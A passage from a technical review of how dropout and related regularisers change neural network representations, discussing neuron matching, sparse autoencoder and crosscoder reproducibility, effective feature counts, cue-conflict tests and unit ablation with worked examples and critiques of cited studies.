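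Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, look for sets of neurons whose joint state matters to the output. They treat each neuron as on (+1) or off (−1). For a set S, they multiply the states of its neurons together, multiply the result by the network's output, and average over the activation patterns that real inputs produce:

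coefficient of S ∝ average of f(x) · Πᵢ xᵢ, with i running over the neurons in S

If the output follows neuron 1, the set {1} has a large coefficient. If the output is +1 when neurons 1 and 2 agree and −1 when they differ, {1, 2} has a large coefficient, but neither {1} nor {2} does. Neurons that always agree are interchangeable in this calculation, so the search keeps the simplest set and records the others as redundant.

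In an MNIST classifier, the sets became smaller and the number of redundant neurons increased as the dropout rate rose. Reing and colleagues use "less distributed" to mean that the sets are smaller. They don't report in the main text how many networks they trained at each rate.

Kerby, White and Moon (2024), in *Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation*, used a measure that ignores the output. The total correlation of a group of neurons is

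TC = ΣH(xᵢ) − H(x₁, x₂, …)

where H is entropy, the amount of information in bits. The first term counts each neuron's information separately, and the second counts what they carry together, so the difference is the information that the neurons share. Kerby's team trained ten pairs of MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers and ten with three. The networks in a pair had the same starting weights, and one of them used dropout at r = 0.5. The team then estimated total correlation on one cluster of test images, mostly fours and nines, by adding up the contributions of the first five shared factors in each layer:

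| Layer | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| First of two | 31.2 | 27.2 |
| Second of two | 51.9 | 98.1 |
| First of three | 33.7 | 26.4 |
| Second of three | 40.8 | 95.9 |
| Third of three | 76.1 | 162.4 |

In the later layers the values roughly doubled, and the reported spreads were all below 9, so random seeds are a very unlikely explanation.

The two studies agree once we apply both definitions to the same code. Suppose four neurons must carry one bit, z. Each neuron can hold a copy of z, or three can be random and the fourth set so that the product of all four equals z.

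| Code | Neurons in the set | Redundant neurons | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies | 1 | 3 | 3 bits |
| Product of four | 4 | 0 | 0 bits |

With r = 0.5, a reader that knows which neurons are missing can recover z from the copies 94% of the time, but from the product only 6% of the time. Dropout therefore favours copies. Moving from products towards copies raises the total correlation and makes the sets smaller, which Reing's team would call less distributed. Many people would call the copies *more* distributed, since each neuron now carries z by itself. Both studies report more redundancy, and the disagreement is about the word "distributed".

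The studies measure slightly different things, though. Total correlation can also rise when neurons mix features without copying any. In the earlier example of two independent features with variances of 4 and 1, a 45-degree rotation raises total correlation from zero to 0.32 bits if the features are Gaussian. Activation Spectroscopy treats two neurons as redundant if they switch on for the same inputs, even when the sizes of their activations carry different information.

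Kerby and colleagues suggest that the slight fall in the first layer occurs because early features, such as clusters of pixels, are sparse and gain little from duplication. Slower learning in that layer could also explain it. Lässig likewise found that dropout had opposite effects at the two ends of small MNIST networks.

### Matching neurons across networks

To compare neurons between a plain network and a dropout network, a researcher first has to decide which neurons correspond. The usual method is to run both networks on the same inputs, correlate every neuron in one with every neuron in the other, and look for the best match. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues did this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) for five GPT-2 models with different random seeds, using 100 million tokens of text. Only 1–5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs across models, but those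 that did usually had a clear interpretation.

This seed baseline makes a regulariser's effect hard to detect. If 97% of neurons have no close counterpart in a second network that differs only in its seed, then getting the same figure for a dropout network is no evidence that dropout changed the features. The permutation test described earlier for whole networks also works here, with the average best-match correlation as the similarity measure.

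Rotation and copying affect the matches differently:

- If the second network carries the same two features, with equal variance, rotated by 45 degrees, the best match for each neuron has a correlation of 0.71. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) likewise gives polysemantic neurons as a reason why direct comparison is difficult.
- If the dropout network has four copies of a neuron, all four match the original perfectly. But a method that pairs neurons one to one leaves three of the copies without a partner, and would report duplication as three new features. Allowing several neurons to share a match, and searching in both directions, avoids this.

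When a neuron is compared with several thousand others, the highest correlation is fairly high by chance alone. Applying a random rotation to one network's activations and matching again gives the score to expect if neurons were no more special than other directions in activation space.

### Labels and their errors

Matching shows that two neurons behave alike, but it doesn't show what they detect. Language models can now write a label for every neuron in a network, but the results depend heavily on the procedure. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. The earlier GPT-4 project could explain fewer than 2% of neurons in the same network, so only the tools and the criterion have changed. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*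 (2026), GPT-5.4 rated sets of four generated images for randomly chosen vision neurons, and only 28% of the neurons passed.

A count of interpretable neurons from one paper therefore can't be used as the baseline for a dropout network in another. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) argues that direct readings of neurons fell out of favour partly for this reason, and that they would be repeatable across models of the same architecture if the inputs, unit of measurement and conditions of use were fixed in advance. This approach suits comparisons of regularisers, which deliberately keep the architecture the same.

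Even when the same procedure is used to label neurons in both networks, labelling errors can make a real difference look smaller. If the tool mislabels a fifth of object neurons as texture neurons and a fifth of texture neurons as object neurons, a true difference of 20 percentage points in the share of object neurons appears as 12 points.

They can also show a difference that doesn't exist. If both networks have 100 object neurons but those in the dropout network are clearer, the tool might identify 75 of them there and only 60 in the plain network. It would then look as if dropout had produced 15 new object detectors. The VGG results suggest this could happen in practice.

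The remedy is to measure the labelling error separately in each condition. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) criticises labels based only on a neuron's strongest activations, because the neuron may have no well-defined function. It proposes building new inputs from the label and checking whether the neuron responds. A researcher can run this test on a random sample of neurons from each condition, without knowing which condition each neuron came from, and use the results to correct the counts. The samples need to be fairly large, because if 75 of 100 labels are confirmed, the true accuracy could still be about 8 points higher or lower, which is more than dropout changed any score in the SemanticLens table.

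## Comparing dictionaries of learned features

A feature in superposition has no neuron of its own, so a comparison of neurons can miss it even when both networks represent it. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions instead. It is a second network, trained on the activations of one layer of the first, that rewrites each activation vector h as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

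z = ReLU(Wh + b)

h′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Entry i has a direction dᵢ in the layer's activation space, and zᵢ is its strength for the current input. Training minimises

|h − h′|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which pushes most of the strengths to zero. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could lower the L1 penalty just by shrinking every zᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ. A popular variant, TopK, has no L1 penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest strengths across a batch, so some inputs can use more entries than others.

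A sparse autoencoder can fit a layer equally well after the layer is rotated, because its encoder and dictionary directions can rotate too. It also needs only one dictionary entry for four identical neurons, because together they form a single direction. Dictionaries can therefore show changes in which features a layer represents, but they are the wrong tool for detecting changes in whether those features align with individual neurons or how many neurons duplicate them.

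To compare two networks, a researcher can train one autoencoder on each and match their entries, or train a single dictionary on both.

### How many entries recur with a new seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, changing only the autoencoder's random seed. They matched the entries as follows:

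1. Each entry has an encoder vector (its row of W) and a decoder vector (its direction dᵢ). They calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of encoder vectors from the two dictionaries, and did the same for the decoder vectors.
2. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, found the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once for encoders and once for decoders.
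3. They counted an entry as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

Dictionaries with 32,768 entries, trained from different seeds on a layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their entries. Dictionaries with 131,000 entries on a layer of the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine seeds on the Pythia layer, about 35% of one dictionary's entries had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched entries had clear, accurate explanations, so they weren't simply failures.

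Larger dictionaries and more active entries per input reduced the overlap, and training the autoencoder for longer increased it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more repeatable than TopK ones.

A comparison between networks must account for variation from the autoencoder's random seed as well as the network's, so it needs several autoencoders per network and several networks per condition. *Position* (2025) recommends reporting the average similarity of matched dictionary entries as a standard measure of consistency between autoencoder runs.

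The matching must also change to compare separately trained networks. Their layers have unrelated coordinates, so the same feature can point in completely different directions, and cosine similarity between the directions means little. One can instead correlate the strengths of the dictionary entries, as in neuron matching. The threshold of 0.7 was for cosine similarity, so it doesn't automatically apply to these correlations.

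### What the missing entries are

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 entries, on one layer of GPT-2. For each entry of one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a matching entry, defined as one with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. On average, an entry had a match in about 75% of them, but the entries fell into two groups, a larger one that recurred in nearly every run and a smaller one that recurred in almost none.

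The unstable entries were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable entries did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable entries to compensate for their lower activity.

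As a group, though, the unstable entries filled a similar part of the activation space in every run, and different autoencoders divided it up differently. So when an entry seems to be missing from a dropout network, the autoencoder may have divided the same subspace into different directions. Comparing the subspaces as well as the entries would help to distinguish this from a feature the network didn't learn.

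Gerasimov and colleagues also built a much more stable dictionary by pooling the entries of several autoencoders, removing near-duplicates, keeping the entries most likely to recur and briefly training the result. It reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary. The method is less suited to testing dropout because it favours common features, whereas dropout should remove weak features first.

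The amount of training data also affects which entries recur. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) used Paulo and Belrose's criterion to compare autoencoders trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, the share of entries in common with the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's at 5 million tokens, so it is a poor indicator of whether the entries have stopped changing.

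Even these figures may be optimistic. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched entries have the same position in both dictionaries. Each dictionary has at least 16,000 positions, so this suggests that the two autoencoders started from the same random weights.

### Features in untrained networks

A dictionary can also contain convincing features that the network never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting models. They had a language model explain each sampled entry, and scored the explanation by how well it identified the tokens that activated the entry.

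In many settings, the randomised models scored about as well as the trained ones. The scores were closer in large models than in the smallest, which had 70 million parameters. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, which removed the connection between words and activations.

In trained models, entries from later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, whereas in randomised models they mostly still responded to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is already sparse when it enters the network, and that random layers preserve or even increase this sparsity.

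Dictionaries trained on a plain network and a dropout network could share many entries just because both networks processed the same text. Training a dictionary on the network at its random starting weights would show which entries were present before any regulariser could act.

There is also a theoretical reason not to equate entries with features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that sparse autoencoders generally recover the true features fully only if these are extremely sparse. In one example, a neuron encodes two features as their difference, f₁ − f₂, and the autoencoder recovers values of 1.0 and 0.8 as 0.2 and 0. If dropout reduces this kind of sharing, as it did in Pona's toy models, the autoencoder may recover features more accurately from the dropout network. More entries for that network would then not mean that it represents more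 features.

### One dictionary for two networks

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which avoids matching altogether. Its encoder reads the activations of networks A and B for the same input and produces one set of strengths. Each entry has two directions, aᵢ for network A and bᵢ for network B, and the crosscoder reconstructs each network's activations from its own directions. The usual loss is

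|h_A − h_A′|² + |h_B − h_B′|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(|aᵢ| + |bᵢ|)

The directions no longer have a fixed length. If only network B uses an entry, aᵢ should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore classify entries by their relative length:

Δᵢ = ½ (1 + (|bᵢ| − |aᵢ|) / max(|aᵢ|, |bᵢ|))

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) classify features with values up to 0.1 as unique to A, between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, and at least 0.9 as unique to B. They compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with a version fine-tuned for chat, and found two ways the L1 penalty makes shared features look unique.

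The first is shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength s in one network whenever it occurs. The best reconstruction under the penalty has strength s − λ/2, or zero if s is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a strength of 1 becomes 0.8 and a strength of 0.1 becomes 0. A feature that is weak in network A then appears absent. This is a serious risk when testing regularisers, because dropout and weight decay both shrink features.

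The second problem is decoupling, where a crosscoder represents a shared feature with two entries, each unique to one network, instead of one shared entry. If the feature has strength 1 and every direction has length 1, the L1 penalty is 2λ either way, so it does not favour the shared entry. BatchTopK does, because it limits the number of active entries and a shared entry uses only one. It also has no penalty on length, so it avoids most of the shrinkage.

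To detect false unique entries, Minder and colleagues scaled each entry's contribution to the chat model to best explain the base model's activations, then divided this scaling factor by the corresponding factor for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the entry is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. To separate the two faults, they calculated the ratio once on what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct, to detect shrinkage, and once on what it had reconstructed, to detect decoupling.

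Most of the 3,176 entries that the L1 crosscoder marked as unique to the chat model failed these checks, while most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. Even for the BatchTopK crosscoder, though, the reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour between the two models over full responses as the dictionary did.

### Networks trained from scratch

The chat model started as a copy of the base model, so their activations have nearly the same coordinates. Plain and dropout networks trained from scratch lack this advantage. In the closest comparison, *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a crosscoder on two small language models that had learned separately from the same text. One was an ordinary, dense network, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some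 of its parts.

Chaudhari and colleagues' standard crosscoder classified many entries as shared although each entry's directions in the two networks had a cosine similarity near zero. They concluded that the crosscoder overestimates what the networks have in common. The low similarity doesn't show this, because even a perfectly shared feature would usually point in unrelated directions in two separately trained networks. They then forced some entries to have the same direction in both networks, which makes sense when one is a fine-tuned copy of the other but much less when the two were trained independently.

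With this remedy, 18,940 entries were shared, 3,226 were unique to the dense network and 910 were unique to the other network. The values of Δ no longer formed three clear groups, and the classification used wider cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7. Without a comparison between two dense networks with different seeds, it's hard to know how much of the imbalance comes from the architecture.

The check for false unique entries also assumes that the two networks share coordinates, because it looks for a direction from one network in the activations of the other. For networks trained from scratch, the check could instead fit a new direction for the entry in the second network. Some fit would occur by chance, so this version would need a baseline from entries with shuffled activations.

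Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) argue in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that standard crosscoders favour shared entries, because an entry that helps to reconstruct both networks reduces the loss more than an entry that helps with only one. Their version reserves part of the dictionary for each network and uses those entries to reconstruct only that network. On artificial data with 2,048 known features, 102 of them unique to one network, it found more of the unique features than a standard crosscoder but also produced more false positives.

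They consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than a false alarm. It's less suitable for testing whether dropout changes features, because the reserved entries exist even if the two networks represent the same features. A control with two plain networks would show how many of these entries get filled without dropout.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that entries unique to one network tend to be more polysemantic and more often active than other entries. Finding polysemantic entries that only the dropout network has would therefore not show that dropout causes polysemanticity.

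### Counting effective features

Instead of asking which features two networks share, one can ask how many each represents. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate each entry's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

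F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four entries with equal shares give F = 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.94 and F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons. The participation ratio is a related count, but it can't exceed the number of neurons, whereas F can be as large as the dictionary.

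To validate the measure F, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 of Elhage and colleagues' toy models, each compressing 20 features into five neurons, at many levels of sparsity. The F values from the autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the models' known weights. This is better evidence for using F to compare networks than for trusting its absolute count of features, and they recommend using F only for comparisons.

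They also applied it to small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. F was about 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting, and performance collapsed when they compressed the models to too few neurons to hold that many features separately. This suggests that F reflects a real limit on capacity, at least in simple tasks.

In the worked example, changing the four features' shares of the activity from equal to 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 lowers F by 36%, although all four features are still there. This is a weakness when studying regularisers, because dropout should give strong features a larger share of the activity, which could lower F without removing any feature.

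The autoencoder's penalty could add to this. If dropout halves all the activations, the reconstruction term becomes a quarter as large but the L1 penalty only half as large. With the same λ, the penalty then pushes weak entries towards zero more strongly. Scaling the activations of every network to the same average size would prevent this.

### Dropout on a parity task

Bereska and colleagues tested dropout on small networks trained on three parity tasks. Each input contained 12 bits, four for each task, and three numbers that indicated which task applied. The network had to determine whether that task's four bits contained an odd number of ones. The networks had one hidden layer of 16, 32, 64 or 128 ReLU units and dropout rates from 0 to 0.9, with five seeds for each setting.

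F fell steadily, by up to 50%, as the dropout rate rose, and it fell more sharply in narrow networks than in wide ones. Accuracy also fell, so the experiment doesn't distinguish a network that solves the task with fewer features from one that has partly failed to learn it. Matching the networks on loss, as Pona did, would help here too.

Parity is also an unusually hard task to combine with dropout. If s is the number of ones, a natural solution uses four hidden units per task, with contributions that largely cancel:

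| Ones (s) | Unit 1: s | Unit 2: −2(s − 1) | Unit 3: 2(s − 2) | Unit 4: −2(s − 3) | Output | Dropout penalty at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | −4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 29 |
| 4 | 4 | −6 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 72 |

The last column is the sum of the squared contributions, as in the earlier formula for a linear readout. With all four bits on, the noise has a standard deviation of about 8.5, while the right answers differ by only 1. The networks were trained on a classification loss and may have found other solutions, but the calculation suggests why accuracy suffered. It also fits the effect of width, because three tasks need 12 units in this solution. A layer of 16 has almost no room for copies, whereas a layer of 128 can hold about ten of each unit and cut the penalty to a tenth. Tasks that depend less on cancellation may lose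 fewer features.

### More polysemantic neurons, less superposition

The result seems to conflict with Marshall and Kirchner's claim that dropout makes neurons polysemantic. Bereska and colleagues use redundancy to reconcile the two. If each feature has to occupy several neurons to survive dropout, it uses more of the layer's capacity, so fewer features fit and the network loses the less useful ones. Each neuron may still take part in several features and so be polysemantic.

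For example, a layer of six neurons could hold six features, one per neuron. With dropout it might hold only three features, a, b and c, and use the other three neurons for the sums a + b, b + c and a + c. Half of the neurons would be polysemantic, while the number of features per neuron would fall from 1 to ½.

This explanation is plausible, and the weaker effect in wide networks supports it, but they did not measure redundancy. A direct test would remove neurons from each network and see how many each feature depends on. If redundancy uses up the capacity, the lost features should be the least useful ones, and each remaining feature should occupy more neurons. Widening the layer at the same dropout rate should then bring the lost features back. If dropout has only slowed learning, longer training should bring them back without extra neurons. Parity suits this test because the relevant bits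 are known, so one can check whether each is still recoverable from the hidden layer.

### A regulariser whose effect changes sign

The same study shows that generalising from one task is risky. Adversarial training regularises a network by training it on inputs with small changes chosen to make it fail, whereas input noise changes inputs at random. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, because an attacker can exploit interference between features. If so, adversarial training should reduce superposition in every case.

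Bereska and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar but harder collection of clothing images, using two to ten classes. With two classes, adversarial training increased the effective number of features, up to double in some cases. With ten classes, it generally reduced the number, by as much as 60%. Greater width had the opposite effect to greater task difficulty. Single-layer networks with only eight units or filters lost features on every task, while the widest gained them even with ten classes.

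Both effects occurred in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where early layers lost up to half of their effective features and late layers gained up to four times as many. When Bereska and colleagues narrowed the network to a quarter of its width, the late layers no longer gained features.

They suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while a network without it has to drop some features. This fits the overall pattern well, but they have no independent measure of how much capacity a task needs, so they can't predict when adversarial training will switch from adding features to removing them. The interpretation also doesn't explain why, with three classes, mild adversarial training increased the number of features and strong training reduced it.

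The effect of dropout might also change sign. The parity experiment varied width but not task difficulty, and dropout had the opposite effect on dense, unequal features in Pona's toy models. A convincing test would vary dropout rate, width and difficulty together, and report results for each layer separately.

Even then, F wouldn't show which features had changed. Bereska and colleagues propose training a joint dictionary on ordinary and adversarially trained networks, to find out whether the extra features are variants of existing ones or replacements for them. The same experiment would work for dropout if it included pairs of networks that differ only in their seed.

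## Testing which features a network relies on

Dictionaries and probes show what a layer represents, but the network's output may depend on only part of it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained AlexNets to name the colour, shape or texture of an object, then trained linear decoders to read all three properties from the frozen layers. When a network was trained on one property, the decoders could still read the other two with above-chance accuracy, although the task didn't need them. They could also read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights. So a decoder may find information that is left over from the input and that later layers don't use.

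The strength of a feature in a layer is also a poor guide to how much the output depends on it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two independent features, each with its own output. The easy feature was the value of one input bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks computed both perfectly on new inputs, but the easy feature explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Keeping only that layer's top two principal components preserved accuracy on the easy feature but reduced accuracy on the hard one to chance.

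### Changing the network or changing the input

Testing whether a network relies on a feature requires changing something and observing the output. Ablation changes the network by replacing a unit's activation with zero, with its average, or with its value on an unrelated input. The choice of replacement can affect the result. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that averages did more damage than zeros in CIFAR-10 networks. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) preferred averages for GPT-2 small because zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on a unit's average as a constant. If dropout lowers average activations, setting a unit to zero is a smaller change in a network trained with dropout than in one trained without it, which could make the dropout network look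 more robust than it is.

A cue-conflict test changes the input instead. Suppose that all triangles in the training images are red and all squares are blue. Colour and shape both give the right label, so ordinary test images can't reveal which one a network uses, but a red square can. Code each cue as +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and compare a network that outputs the colour cue with one that outputs the average of the two cues:

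| Colour, shape | Colour only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1, −1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1, +1 | −1 | 0 |

A related test randomises one cue and leaves the other informative. With random colours, the first network's accuracy falls to 50%, while the second is still right 75% of the time if it guesses when the cues disagree.

### Easy cues against reliable ones

Hermann and Lampinen tested both redundant and unequal cues. Their image experiments used 100,000 synthetic pictures combining ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. When two properties predicted the label equally well, the trained networks represented colour much more clearly than shape, and shape much more clearly than texture. In untrained networks, colour was also the easiest to decode and texture the hardest. In some AlexNet layers, training made the less clearly represented property harder to decode. These experiments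 measured decodability, so they don't settle which cue the outputs depended on.

A second set of experiments did test which features the networks used. Each input had 32 bits, half carrying an easy cue that a single linear layer could extract and half carrying a hard cue that required an XOR (whether two values differ). The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, while the researchers varied how often the easy cue matched it from 50% to 100%. They trained small fully connected networks on 256 examples, with five runs per setting, then tested them on inputs where one cue carried no information.

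When the easy cue was right 80% of the time, the networks already relied on it more than on the hard cue. This is a poor policy because, if the two cues make independent errors, the hard cue is right in 69% of the cases where they disagree. The decoders could recover the easy cue even when it was useless, but they recovered the hard cue reliably only when the network was using it.

With so few examples, the networks may have failed to learn the hard cue well, rather than learning it and still relying on the other. The NeurIPS *Meta Review* (2020) of the paper raised two further concerns: the difficulty of the features was not controlled, and the results might not transfer to real images. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) partly addresses the second. It varied how predictive a cue was and how easily a network could extract it, and found that standard vision networks relied on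 some cues more than their predictive value justified, including in naturalistic images.

### Whether regularisers change the choice

Dropout could influence this choice in either direction. If both cues are simple, its penalty favours using both. In the colour and shape example, with r = 0.5 on the two inputs, the penalty is 1 for the colour-only network and 0.5 for the network that uses both. If the hard cue combines several inputs, dropout weakens it more than the easy one, just as it weakens other interactions between inputs. Dropout on hidden units might not affect the choice, because the network can reduce the penalty by copying the easy cue onto more units.

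*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that dropout and L2 regularisation did not change which features networks relied on. Its synthetic data had one linear feature and several harder ones, in which seven strips alternated between the two classes. The networks had one or two hidden layers of 100 units and were trained with dropout rates of 0, 0.05 and 0.1 and two strengths of L2 penalty. Every network classified the data perfectly, and randomising the harder features did not affect performance, but randomising the linear feature reduced it to chance. However, these dropout rates are low, and a network that used the linear feature had almost no error left for training to correct.

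Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, found the opposite in language models. They tested whether BERT and ALBERT, a related model with fewer parameters, used gender as a cue to a person's profession. One test measured how readily a model linked "she" to each profession, and correlated this with the share of women in that profession. Another compared how similar a model rated sentences such as "A nurse is walking" to "A man is walking" and to "A woman is walking". A correlation of zero would mean that, by that measure, the model did not rely on the stereotype.

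The researchers raised BERT's dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.15 on attention weights and to 0.2 on hidden activations during 100,000 extra training steps. They used a rate of 0.05 for ALBERT, which normally has no dropout.

| Measure | BERT Large, before → after | ALBERT Large, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gender correlation, pronouns | 0.37 → 0.10 | 0.50 → 0.21 |
| Gender correlation, sentence similarity | 0.56 → 0.43 | 0.64 → 0.51 |
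| Gender gap in classifying biographies (slope) | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.36 → 0.36 |
| Score on the pronoun task | 0.93 → 0.88 | 0.92 → 0.91 |
| Score on the similarity task | 0.89 → 0.82 | 0.91 → 0.90 |

The ALBERT result is more convincing because the model's performance hardly changed. But neither comparison isolates the effect of dropout, because the baselines were the public models, which had no extra training. For BERT, the search over dropout rates included the standard value of 0.1, so extra training at that rate would have been the right control. Webster and colleagues also reported the settings with the lowest gender correlations, and they measured variation across repeated fine-tuning runs, not repeated pretraining. A correlation can also fall because a model's scores have become noisier, even if gender still shifts them by the same amount on average.

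When researchers froze most of BERT's layers before fine-tuning, the model with more dropout lost accuracy. They took this as a sign that dropout had removed some useful features. Similarly, the ResNet-50 trained with dropout transferred less well.

The effect of weight decay also seems to depend on the rest of the training procedure. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) compared methods that penalise a network for using marked parts of an image. For four of the methods, the network's independence from misleading cues on the DecoyDERM data set correlated closely with the strength of weight decay and hardly depended on how many images had marks. For another method, weight decay made no difference.

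Lampinen and colleagues found that the optimiser matters in a similar way, although they measured how strongly networks represented features, not whether they used them. With plain gradient descent or Adagrad, the easy feature dominated at every dropout rate at which the networks learned. With most other optimisers, moderate or high dropout removed or reversed this imbalance, but only once training had converged. Earlier in training, when accuracy on the hard feature was between 90% and 95%, the easy feature dominated with all of them. In transformers trained on more complex sequence tasks, dropout changed little.

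These imbalances can affect which features later classifiers rely on. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the hidden layers of their small networks, using a label that both features predicted equally well. The classifiers favoured the easy feature if both features predicted the label strongly. Running this test on the networks trained with dropout would show whether reversing the imbalance also reverses the preference.

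Retraining only a network's last layer, on data where the cues no longer agree, can help distinguish the features the network has learned from those it relies on. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) used this method to study training length. Longer training sometimes lowered the original network's accuracy on its worst group of examples, but after about five epochs it made little difference to the accuracy of the network with a retrained last layer, because the features were still there and the original last layer had used them badly. If dropout changed a network's accuracy on conflicting cues before such retraining but not after it, dropout would have changed which features the network relied on and left the features it learned much the same. Where dropout is applied may also matter, because *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025)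 found that early layers contributed to shortcut learning mostly by encoding the misleading cue, and late layers mostly by losing the real one.

### Removing more and more units

Morcos and colleagues directly tested how much networks rely on their units. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST with dropout at r = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, using either the true labels or random ones, which a network can only memorise. They then set units to zero in random order and tracked training accuracy.

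All the networks lost little accuracy until the share of removed units reached the dropout rate used in training. After that, the networks trained on random labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true labels. The networks trained on true labels were about equally robust at all three dropout rates, and none were trained without dropout (r = 0), so the comparison doesn't show how much of their robustness came from dropout. The earlier AlexNet series did include r = 0, and there more dropout made networks more robust to removing units, up to r = 0.7.

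Morcos and colleagues explain the limit by arguing that dropout encourages a network to form only as many copies of a feature as it needs to withstand the dropout used in training. A rough calculation shows how this could produce a sharp fall. Suppose that recalling a memorised label requires 50 features, each copied onto five units. If each unit is removed independently with probability q, all 50 features survive with probability (1 − q⁵)⁵⁰. This is 89% when q = 0.3, 20% when q = 0.5 and 2% when q = 0.6.

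Batch normalisation had a broader effect. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with four networks per condition, those with batch normalisation were consistently more robust when units were removed. Their individual units were also less selective for one class but carried more information about class overall. Morcos and colleagues contrast this with dropout, but they tested the two methods on different architectures and data, so the comparison isn't direct.

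Removing a unit can barely change a network's overall accuracy but greatly reduce its accuracy on a few classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that detected beds from an AlexNet that recognised 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15.

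They then trained a version with dropout at r = 0.5 on whole channels of conv5. In this version, removing any one conv5 unit did much less damage to the class it affected most, while removing units from the previous layer did more. Using Network Dissection, they also found far fewer interpretable units in conv5. This is a more direct test than the earlier AlexNet comparison by Bau and colleagues, because dropout there acted only on later layers. It seems to have made features less aligned with individual neurons in conv5. But the dropout network was 2% less accurate, and the study appears to compare only one network of each kind.

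### Two units that can each do the job

The smaller damage per unit doesn't mean that the network relies less on beds. Suppose that units A and B both output 1 when a bed is present and 0 otherwise, and the next layer computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B)

The output is 1 if either unit is on. For an image with a bed:

| Units removed | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| A and B | 0 |

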